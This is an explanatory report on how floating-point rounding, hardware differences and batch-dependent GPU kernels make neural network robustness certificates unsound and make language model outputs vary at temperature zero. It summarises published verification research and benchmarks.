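# How Hardware Noise and Nondeterminism Undermine Guarantees About Neural Networks

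## What a proof about a neural network covers, and what the machine computes

Neural network verification produces mathematical proofs about trained neural networks. Unlike testing, which tries a finite number of inputs, a proof covers every input in a stated region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by a small change in brightness. Engineers want such proofs for networks that advise pilots, read traffic signs or screen software for malware, where a single wrong answer can do harm.

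A proof about a neural network is usually about a mathematical function that works with real numbers of unlimited precision and has fixed weights (the numbers set by training). The computer that runs the network uses numbers of limited precision, rounds after most operations, and adds up long sums in an order that the proof doesn't specify. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch the "implementation gap" and observes that most publications in the field silently assume that a guarantee for the function carries over to the implementation. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a proof can be about one object while the deployed system executes another. In this report, the idealised network is the function in the proof, and the deployed network is whatever a particular machine computes.

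### Scores, regions and certificates

A feed-forward classifier passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In the inner layers, an activation function then transforms the total. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common choice, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The margin over a competing class is the winning score minus that class's score.

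Researchers have studied robustness more than any other property. A network is robust at a given input if it assigns the same class to every input within a stated distance, and a proof of this is called a robustness certificate. This means the predicted class must keep a positive margin over every other class throughout that region.

Such a region contains infinitely many points, so a verifier (a program that searches for the proof) cannot run the network on each of them. The simplest alternative is interval propagation, in which the verifier passes a whole range of values through the network at once. The small classifier below has two inputs and two hidden neurons. Its first neuron and input ranges come from an example in Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021); the second neuron and the scores are additions. The region contains every point whose coordinates lie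 within 0.5 of the input (0.5, 2.5).

| Step | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | x1 and x2 | [0, 1] and [2, 3] |
| First neuron, total | 2·x1 + x2 | [2, 5] |
| First neuron, after ReLU | h1 | [2, 5] |
| Second neuron, total | x1 − x2 | [−3, −1] |
| Second neuron, after ReLU | h2 | [0, 0] |
| Score of class A | h1 | [2, 5] |
| Score of class B | h2 + 1 | [1, 1] |

Class A scores at least 2 everywhere in the region and class B scores exactly 1, so the margin is at least 1 and the verifier can issue a certificate.

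The method works because each step keeps every value that the idealised network could produce. If x lies between two bounds and y between two others, then x + y lies between the sums of the bounds. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and interval propagation is sound. It is not complete, because it fails to prove some true properties. Albarghouthi shows why with a network that computes x + (−x). The answer is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the intervals [0, 1] and [−1, 0] add up to [−1, 1], because the method treats the two terms as if they varied independently.

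Complete verifiers for ReLU networks translate the network into a system of constraints and pass it to a solver. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Albarghouthi acknowledges that real networks run on floating-point, fixed-point or integer arithmetic, and that a solver could in principle reason about the individual bits. Doing so takes more computation than reasoning about real numbers, so most researchers model the network with real numbers. Their soundness proofs therefore apply to the idealised network.

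### How a computer stores and adds numbers

Most networks compute in floating point. A floating-point number has a sign, a significand that holds its leading digits, and an exponent that places the binary point. For example, 6.5 is +1.101 in binary times 2^2. Many ordinary numbers have no exact floating-point form. Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* gives the example of 0.1, whose binary digits repeat forever, so a machine stores a nearby number instead.

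The length of the significand sets the precision. If it has p bits and the machine rounds to the nearest available number, one operation causes a relative error of at most u = 2^-p, the unit roundoff. The survey by Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), *Floating-point arithmetic*, lists the parameters of the common formats, from which these figures follow:

| Format | Significand bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest finite number |
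|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53, about 1.1 × 10^-16 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24, about 6.0 × 10^-8 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float16 | 11 | 2^-11, about 4.9 × 10^-4 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2^-8, about 3.9 × 10^-3 | 3.4 × 10^38 |

The IEEE 754 standard of 1985 requires the basic operations to return the exact result, correctly rounded. For two stored numbers a and b, the computed sum is therefore (a + b)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u. The same rule holds for products and quotients unless the result is too large or too close to zero for the format. Most error analysis starts from this rule. Boldo and colleagues caution that the specialised cores built for machine learning often lack clear documentation of their arithmetic, which makes it very hard to prove anything about programs that run on them.

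Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of the terms can change the total. For example, evaluating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in float32 gives 0. Neighbouring float32 numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so 2^24 + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the default rule rounds a tie to the neighbour with an even significand, which is 2^24. Float32 gives 1 if the machine subtracts first and then adds the 1. Evaluating from left to right in float64 also gives 1, because float64 can represent 2^24 + 1 exactly.

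Rounding can break a property that holds for all real numbers. SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show that it can decrease when computed in float32. At 15 the function returns 0.9375, but at about 15.0000029 it returns about 0.93749994. For the second input, the denominator falls halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds up, which outweighs the small increase in the numerator.

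A neuron adds many products, and the rounding errors accumulate. The error of a sum of n products is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition, again provided that nothing overflows or comes too close to zero. With a thousand products, this factor is about 0.00006 in float32 but about 48 in bfloat16, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

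### One function, many possible outputs

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) introduces a notation that distinguishes the idealised network from the deployed one. With the weights left out of the formula, f(x) is the idealised network's output on input x, and r(x; E) is the deployed network's output in environment E. E includes everything that can affect the arithmetic, such as the number format, hardware, software libraries, batch size and order of operations. If that order can change from run to run, r(x; E) is the set of all outputs with a nonzero chance of occurring.

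A single neuron can produce such a set. Suppose it adds the values 256, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and keeps its running total in bfloat16, where the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. The exact total is 260. If the machine adds from left to right, 256 + 1 is a tie and rounds back to 256. The same happens with each remaining 1, so the result is 256. If it adds the four ones first, it gets 4 and then 260. If it adds two of the ones to 256 separately and then adds the other two as a pair, it gets 258. For this neuron, f(x) is 260, and r(x; E) is {256, 258, 260} when E allows any order.

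A proof about the deployed network has to cover every member of r(x; E) for every machine-representable input x in the region. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds f, and practically sound if it correctly bounds r. Running a theoretically sound verifier in exact arithmetic does not make it practically sound, because its conclusion is still about f.

Interval propagation can bound r when the environment is deterministic and the verifier follows its exact order, precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails if the machine may use any order, because for some sums and some orders chosen by the verifier, the interval misses an output that the machine can return. In the five-term sum, a verifier that adds the ones first obtains the interval [260, 260], which contains f(x) but misses 256 and 258. A verifier that starts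 from 256 and rounds each bound outward in bfloat16 obtains [256, 264], which contains all three outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a file in ONNX, the common exchange format for neural networks, does not record the order of the operations, so the verifier cannot use the file to choose an order.

### How much margin a certificate needs

The deviation is the distance between the deployed network's output and the idealised network's output for the same input. A certificate for the idealised network can still be useful for the deployed one, provided the deviation is small compared with the margin.

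Suppose that throughout the region every deployed score lies within d of its idealised value, and that the idealised margin never falls below m. Let A be the idealised score of the winning class and B that of any competitor, and let A′ and B′ be the scores that the machine returns. In the worst case rounding lowers the winner by d and raises the competitor by d, so

A′ − B′ ≥ (A − d) − (B + d) = (A − B) − 2d ≥ m − 2d.

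If m is greater than 2d, the deployed margin is positive everywhere in the region and the certificate survives.

The two-neuron classifier passes easily, with a smallest margin of 1. In float32, doubling x1 causes no error because it changes only the exponent. The one addition that follows yields at most 5, so the score of class A is off by at most 5 × 2^-24, or about 3 × 10^-7. The score of class B is exact, because x1 − x2 stays negative after rounding and ReLU turns it into 0. So 2d is about 6 × 10^-7, more than a million times smaller than the margin. In bfloat16, 2d is still only about 0.04.

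The five-term sum can produce a false certificate, meaning one that the deployed network's behaviour contradicts. Suppose the sum is the score of class A, class B has a fixed score of 258, and the region contains only this one input. In the idealised network, class A scores 260 and wins by a margin of 2. A bfloat16 machine that adds from left to right returns 256 for class A, so class B wins. Here d is 4, so the certificate would have needed a margin above 8. In float32 every partial total is exact, so d is 0 and the same certificate holds.

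A machine can still pick the right class when the margin is below 2d. A bfloat16 machine that adds the ones first, for example, still picks class A. The inequality is a sufficient condition, and it can be stricter than necessary because it assumes that both scores are off by the full d in opposite directions.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, proves a sharper version for networks with ReLU and similar activations. Murray bounds the deviation of the margin itself, which is never more than 2d, and starts from the margin that the machine actually reports at the central input x. The certificate holds for the deployed network if

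reported margin at x − L·ε − (deviation bound at x + deviation bound over the region) > 0,

and if no operation overflows. Here ε is the radius of the region and L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the idealised margin can change per unit of distance. The deviation enters twice because the argument has to cross between the two networks twice. It goes from the reported margin at x to the idealised one, then moves through the region using L, and finally returns to the deployed margin at the other input. It cannot stay with the deployed network all the way, since rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, and no Lipschitz constant allows for that. Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations, so an error there can make m look larger than it is.

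### Four kinds of departure

Everything now depends on d, and what anyone can know about d varies with the cause of the deviation.

Sometimes the difference between the network in the proof and what the machine computes is bounded and repeatable. A machine with a fixed number format, fixed software and a fixed order of operations always returns the same output for the same input. An analyst can calculate a bound on the difference from the weights and the unit roundoff, or have the verifier simulate the machine's arithmetic step by step. The difference caused by quantisation, which stores or computes the network with fewer bits, is also bounded and repeatable as long as the execution is fixed.

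The deviation can also vary while staying bounded. A different processor or batch size may change the order of addition, and then r(x; E) has several members. The error bound for sums still applies because it holds for every order. For the five-term sum, the bound is about 5.1, while the true worst case is 4. But inferring d from test runs no longer works, because one machine may never produce the output that another returns.

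Analog hardware, which computes with electrical currents, adds random noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, no finite bound d on the deviation is certain to hold, so the guarantee can only be probabilistic. An engineer can choose d so that the deviation exceeds it in, say, at most one run in a million. If m is greater than 2d, a run on any one input in the region gives the certified class with probability at least 999,999 in a million.

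A fault can cause a deviation of any size. If a single exponent bit flips in memory, a float32 weight of 0.5 can become about 1.7 × 10^38, an error too large for any realistic margin to absorb. The guarantee then has to rest on the assumption that such faults do not occur, or on a separate mechanism that catches them.

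## How rounding error produces false robustness certificates

Rounding error in the deployed network or in the verifier's arithmetic can make a certificate false. Early attacks exploited a mixture of the two, and only later work separated them cleanly.

### Rounding in the network

By the margin inequality, rounding in the network can make a certificate false only if the smallest margin in the region is no more than 2d. Few inputs have a margin that small in float32, so a random search would rarely find a false certificate. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to demonstrate false certificates systematically, by constructing images whose smallest margin is almost zero.

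They trained small convolutional networks on two standard datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Their verifier was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial solver called Gurobi. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the region let each pixel change by up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The goal was an adversarial example, meaning an input inside the certified region that the deployed network puts in a different class. The search has three steps:

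1. Take a test image that the verifier certifies and darken it by multiplying every pixel by a number α. Adjust α until the verifier still certifies the image but refuses if α falls by another 10^-7 or less.
2. Find the point in the darkened image's region where the margin is smallest. To do this, raise the margin that the verifier has to prove, in ever finer steps, until it returns a counterexample.
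3. Change small patches of that counterexample at random, by at most 2 × 10^-7 per pixel, without leaving the region. Keep every change that lowers the margin on the deployed network, and stop after 1,000 rounds.

The last step works because a deployed network's scores do not vary smoothly at this scale. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by up to a millionth, the scores jumped irregularly. No ReLU switched on or off, so the idealised network's scores would have changed linearly, and the jumps must have come from rounding.

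Software libraries offer several algorithms for convolution, the operation that slides a small grid of weights across an image, and each algorithm rounds differently. Jia and Rinard attacked five convolution implementations included in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. They tested each implementation on 32 images from each of two datasets and found an adversarial example in 82 of the 320 cases.

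| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication on a CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch's default on a CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication on a GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication on a GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd convolution on a GPU | 7 | 25 |

In the other 238 cases, the third step started too far from the boundary because the verifier ran out of time or its arithmetic differed too much from the implementation's. The search succeeded whenever the deployed margin at the start of that step was below 8.3 × 10^-7. In 18 cases the margin was already negative, so the verifier's counterexample refuted the certificate without any random changes.

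Winograd convolution was the easiest to exploit, with 32 successes in 64 cases. It saves multiplications by computing several neighbouring outputs together. For a filter three pixels wide, it needs four multiplications to produce two outputs, while the direct method needs six. The saving comes from working with sums and differences of pixels, and these can lose information. Take a filter with weights 1, 0 and 0, which simply copies the first of three pixels p, q and r. The Winograd method computes the copy as

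(p − r) + (q + r)/2 + (r − q)/2.

In exact arithmetic this equals p. But if p is 2^-26, q is 0 and r is 1, a float32 machine rounds p − r to −1, and the result is 0. The direct method multiplies r by zero and returns p exactly.

In Winograd convolution, computing larger blocks of outputs saves more multiplications but increases rounding error. *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution* (Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) shows that the worst-case error grows at least exponentially with the size of the convolution. The method treats pixels and weights as coefficients of polynomials and evaluates those polynomials at chosen points, so its matrices contain powers of the points. *NOVA* (2025), a search for better points, confirms that the standard points become exponentially more sensitive to error as blocks grow.

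A verifier that underestimates robustness leaves a margin that can absorb some rounding error. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the darkened versions. To make CROWN issue a false certificate, they had to choose the network's weights as well. They built a network in which one class has a constant score of 10^-7 and CROWN calculates the other class's score as exactly 0 throughout the region. Rounding raised the second score above 10^-7 in all five implementations.

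Verifying a slightly larger region than necessary does not guarantee robustness in the region the user needs. If the user needs a radius of 0.09999 and the verifier checks 0.1, Jia and Rinard argue, the extra 0.00001 may not cover the rounding error. Someone who controls the weights can scale the scores, and the rounding errors with them, by any factor.

The 82 successes do not show how much of the error came from the networks alone, because Gurobi, which computes in float64, also makes errors. Jia and Rinard allowed 3 × 10^-6 for Gurobi's errors in their search.

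The same mismatch turns up in ordinary verification work, without an attacker. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how the organisers settled disagreements between verifiers. A tool that declared a property false had to supply an input as a counterexample, and the organisers ran the network on that input with a standard program, ONNX Runtime. Some tools had reported outputs that differed from ONNX Runtime's, so the organisers ignored the reported outputs and used ONNX Runtime's instead.

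### Rounding in the verifier

A linear classifier shows most simply how a verifier's own arithmetic can go wrong. Such a classifier has weights w and a bias b, and it chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b. The exact distance from an input x to the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. No smaller change to x can alter the class, so R is the largest radius that a certifier may honestly report. A program that evaluates the formula rounds at every step, and the radius it reports can be slightly too large.

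Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples in the gap between the exact radius and the reported one. They moved from x straight towards the boundary by the reported radius, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point vectors. An attempt succeeded if the class changed and the perturbation's length did not exceed the reported radius.

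That length must also be computed, and an error in it can make the attack look more successful than it is. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes under two rules. The lenient rule used the length computed in ordinary floating point, and the strict rule used an upper bound that holds despite rounding. On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the success rate levelled off at around 50% under the lenient rule and 5% under the strict one. The lenient rate was around 50% because the reported radius was too large in about half of the trials, as one would expect if rounding goes up as often as down.

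The success rate on linear classifiers trained to tell two MNIST digits apart reached 23.24% under the lenient rule and 0.16% under the strict one. In one example, with brightness measured from 0 to 255, the reported radius was 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial image was 333.6087764918924 away, so the certificate was false by a difference in the thirteenth decimal place.

For neural networks, Jin and colleagues instead started with an adversarial image, then ran a verifier on a region just large enough to include it. A verifier based on Gurobi wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 such regions (15.8%) for a network with 100 hidden neurons. Another verifier, β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 for a network with one hidden neuron. These tests used only the lenient rule. The error rates are weak evidence of how often a routine certificate is false, because the researchers tested only radii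 at which they already had an adversarial image.

The rounding error can be large. With inputs of 3.3 × 10^9, weights of 3.3 × 10^-9 and up to 1,000 dimensions, the error in the radius reached about 1,000, so subtracting a small safety margin such as 0.1 does not always work. Jin and colleagues recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds every bound outward. The certifier then reports the lower end of the final interval, which cannot exceed the exact radius. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers no longer succeeded. The method accounts for rounding in the calculation of the radius, but rounding in a deployed neural network must still be bounded separately.

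### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate by sampling, so it can be used on networks too large for most other methods. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them with an ordinary network, and returns the most common class. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

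With two classes and bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ, the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the probability that the classifier assigns the winning class to a noisy copy of the input. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Because p is computed from a finite sample, the certificate has a small chance, usually set at 0.1%, of being wrong even in exact arithmetic.

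Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, break this guarantee with a classifier that takes a single number. It returns class 1 if

(x − a) + a = x, where a = 210/255,

and class 0 otherwise. The equation holds for every real number, so the idealised classifier always returns 1. In floating point, the equation can fail because the subtraction may discard the last digits of x.

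When the procedure adds noise to a, the computer rounds each noisy copy during the addition, and the rounded copies pass the test almost every time. All 100,000 copies in the example got class 1. Allowing for sampling error, p is about 0.994 and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.52, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.26. The point 0 is well inside that radius, about 0.82 from a, but its noisy copies pass the test only 46% of the time, which gives class 0 the majority.

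False certificates arise because noisy copies of nearby inputs overlap much less in floating point than in theory. Rounding leaves a trace of the original input in the last digits of each copy, which a classifier can detect using only standard linear layers and ReLUs. These traces add up over the thousands of values in an image. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein construct a second image that differs by at most 2/255 per value, and estimate a probability of only about 2 × 10^-7 that a noisy copy of the first could also have come from the second. They also describe a classifier that gets a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

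Voráček and Hein remove the traces by rounding every noisy pixel to a whole brightness level before it reaches the network. They calculate the probability of each rounded noise level to very high precision and use random 64-bit integers to pick one. Adding floating-point noise and then rounding would not quite be enough, because the usual generators of bell-curve noise also make rounding errors. In their example, the certified radius falls from 1.26 to 0.6, so the certified region no longer reaches the point 0. The theorem behind randomised smoothing allows any base classifier whose outputs do not depend on earlier calls, so rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificate as long as the network computes the same function during certification and use.

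The repair barely slows certification for images. When the researchers reused the same noise for all images, it increased the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. On a standard network with σ = 0.25, the usual method certified 60.2% of 500 test images at a radius of 0.5, and the repaired method certified 60.0%. Rounding evidently had little effect on certification for the ordinary networks they tested.

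Jin and colleagues also reported attacks on randomised smoothing, with a success rate of up to 21.11%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They object that Jin and colleagues took a simple majority among the noisy copies without checking whether it was statistically significant, and tried many candidates, so some apparent successes may have been luck. Jin and colleagues' figures fit this objection, because at the same noise level the success rate fell from 21.11% with 100 noisy copies to 4.79% with 10,000.

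### Testing a certifier that does not round

Murray tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. The certifier uses a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network, which usually overestimates how fast the margin can fall. Murray asked whether this makes the certifier conservative enough to offset the network's rounding error.

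Rounding error can cause a certifier to declare a point robust within a radius that contains an adversarial example. To find such false certificates, Murray started from test images for three ordinary networks, crossed the decision boundary with a standard attack, and then searched back along the line. The search found false certificates for all three networks, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each. In float32, their certified radii ranged from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 normally used with these networks. The radii were smaller in more precise formats, ranging from about 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 in float64 and from 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 in float16.

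In a second search, Murray took every test image certified at the standard radius and looked for another image within that radius that the float32 network classifies differently, with both images restricted to ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The search found none for any of the three networks. Such a counterexample can exist only if the rounding errors at the two images together exceed the slack with which the first image passed the check plus the certifier's overestimate of the fall in the margin. In these networks, the errors were far smaller than the slack on most images.

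Murray then changed the networks to make the rounding errors large. In the MNIST network, Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and changed the output layer's biases to subtract the resulting contribution. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel except for a small effect of the ReLUs, which no longer set negative totals to zero because the added bias makes them positive. The Lipschitz constants stay the same because they depend on the weights and not on the biases.

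In float32 the cancellation is incomplete. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to hidden values of 0.27 and 0.29 gives 1,000,000.25 and 1,000,000.3125. After subtraction, the difference between them is 0.0625 instead of 0.02. The output layer also multiplies these large values by its weights and sums the products, which adds rounding errors in proportion to their size. Subtracting the compensating bias removes the large values but not the errors. Murray found that the deviation grew by about six orders of magnitude.

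| Network | Standard radius | Added bias | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are ordinary test images at the standard radii. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss adversarial examples. Little else about the networks looks wrong. The altered MNIST network classifies 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certifies 9,549 of the 10,000 images.

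### The risk to an ordinary model

The risk of a false certificate appears small for ordinary inputs to a float32 network that nobody has tampered with. Murray's search found no false certificates among test images at the standard radii, and Voráček and Hein's repaired procedure certified nearly the same images as the original.

Jia and Rinard found false certificates at standard radii on untampered networks, but only by choosing the input to suit the attack and using a verifier with almost no slack. Even then the attacker gains little, because the verifier would not have certified the image if it had been another ten-millionth darker. The margin for error is smaller at lower precision, where Murray's false certificates had radii thousands of times larger than in float32.

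A user who receives a network from someone else cannot assume that its rounding errors are small. The user could not have detected the alterations in Murray's networks from their accuracy or their certificates. Szász and colleagues go further, with networks that detect the environment in which they run.

Searching for adversarial examples cannot rule them out, because a search covers so little of the region. Murray's attack tried at most 1,000 candidates around each test image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing any subset of them by one brightness level stays within the radius of 0.3, so the region contains at least 2^784 images, or about 10^236. Standard attacks also follow the gradient, the direction in which the scores change fastest, but Jin and colleagues point out that rounding errors need not follow it.

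*SoundnessBench* (2024) shows that standard attacks can miss adversarial examples deliberately hidden in test networks. The benchmark is not specific to rounding, but it exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers that had declared such networks robust. Voráček and Hein found no substantial errors in the ordinary networks they tested, but still warn that "a lack of a counterexample is not a proof". A proof needs an upper bound on the deviation that holds at every input in the region, and Murray's certifier calculates one.

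## Why one model gives different outputs on different machines and runs

The certificates examined so far concern small networks that run in one fixed way, which large language models rarely do. The company serving a model may process the same prompt on different processors, alone or together with other people's prompts, and the answers can differ even when random sampling is turned off.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program that runs the model then draws a token according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In the idealised network, greedy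 decoding always gives the same text for the same prompt.

### How a GPU divides a long sum

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many cores that calculate at the same time, and a kernel is a program that carries out one operation on them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains how kernels divide this work among the cores.

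The simplest kernel cuts the result matrix into square tiles and gives each tile to one core. That core computes every sum in its tile from beginning to end, so no sum is divided. But a result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, gives only 64 tiles, and a GPU with 114 cores would leave 50 of them idle. To use the idle cores, a kernel can divide the sums themselves. This method is called split-K, where K is the length of the sum:

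1. Cut each sum of K products into consecutive segments.
2. Let different cores add up the segments at the same time, so that each core produces a partial sum.
3. Add the partial sums together.

Splitting a sum changes how its terms are grouped, and therefore how the results are rounded. Suppose a kernel adds 128, 0.5, 0.5 and −128 and stores its totals in bfloat16, where the numbers just above 128 are 1 apart.

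| Grouping | Partial sums | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One core, left to right | 128 + 0.5 rounds to 128, and so does the next addition | 0 |
| Two cores, two terms each | 128 + 0.5 rounds to 128; 0.5 − 128 is exactly −127.5 | 0.5 |

The exact sum is 1, so both answers are wrong. GPUs usually keep running totals at a higher precision than bfloat16, which reduces such differences but does not remove them.

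The grouping depends first on the batch, the set of requests that the server processes together. Splitting the sums is more useful for a single request, which produces few tiles, than for a large batch, which produces many. The software library may also switch to a different kernel when the batch size changes. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, on six matrix shapes from real models and three types of GPU. They computed the same request at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64. For every shape and GPU, the results at all eleven sizes above 1 differed from the result for a single request.

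The output depends on the type of GPU because a common rule chooses the number of segments to keep all the cores busy. For one matrix multiplication, Cooper and colleagues found that this rule gives 2 segments on an A100 (108 cores), 8 on an L40S (142 cores) and 16 on an H100 (114 cores). When they tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 segments on six shapes, they got five different outputs for each shape. The matrix units inside the cores also round differently from one GPU generation to the next.

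When several GPUs share one model, each computes part of a sum and they then combine the parts, so the number of GPUs also affects how the terms are grouped. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-42* that a classical method, which passes the partial sums around a ring, adds them in an order that depends on a request's position in the batch.

### Variation between identical runs, and dependence on the batch

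Some kernels return different results even when nothing about the run has changed. They use atomic addition, in which each core adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on the order in which the cores finish. Cooper and colleagues ran a split-K kernel of this kind 50 times on the same data. In 15 of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU, they got 50 different results. A version that added the partial sums in a fixed order gave the same result in all 50 runs and was slightly faster.

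*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the varying outputs of language models to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation incomplete because the kernels that generate text rarely use atomic addition. As a demonstration, the lab multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

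These kernels return the same outputs when the server receives exactly the same set of requests, but their result for one request depends on how many others share the batch. A user cannot see or control the other requests, and their number changes with server load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism.

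An engineer who tests a model by repeating a prompt on an otherwise idle machine may get the same answer a thousand times and never see the other outputs in r(x; E), which a busy server can return.

### From the last digit to a different text

A rounding difference changes the text only if two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model answered the same question twice in bfloat16. In one run, the most likely next token was "know" at 49.75%, with "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two logits, which is the spacing between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. For logits of that size, a single rounding step could therefore produce the near-tie in the second run.

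Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The full 1,000-token answers included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

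Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again in changing batches, and compared the two outputs for each request. The outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it, most pairs had almost no further stretch of text in common.

By the margin inequality, greedy decoding is sure to pick the same token if the gap between the top two logits is more than twice the deviation. This condition applies at every token, and a long answer contains thousands of them. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap at 2.6 million positions. The median was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1 and about one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. When they changed the type of GPU, the gap shifted by a median of 0.063 in bfloat16.

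These two measurements are enough to estimate how often texts diverge. Near zero, the share of positions with a gap below g is roughly 0.1 × g. A shift flips the token only if it exceeds the gap and goes in the right direction, which it does half the time. With a shift of 0.063, the chance of a flip is about 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.3% per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one flip is

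1 − (1 − 0.00315)^1000 ≈ 96%.

Computing in float32 reduces the median shift between an A100 and an L40S to about 0.000018, for which the same calculation predicts a flip rate of 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues compared a fuller version of this estimate with the measured rates in 18 cases, and the median ratio of predicted to measured was 1.5. The number of near-ties falls in proportion to the gap, so ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many flips, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

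### How much the outputs vary

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on math and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation across these configurations for one reasoning model and one ordinary model. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

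| Model and test | Accuracy, bfloat16 (points) | Accuracy, float32 (points) | Length, bfloat16 (tokens) | Length, float32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 2,774 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0 | 53 | 0 |

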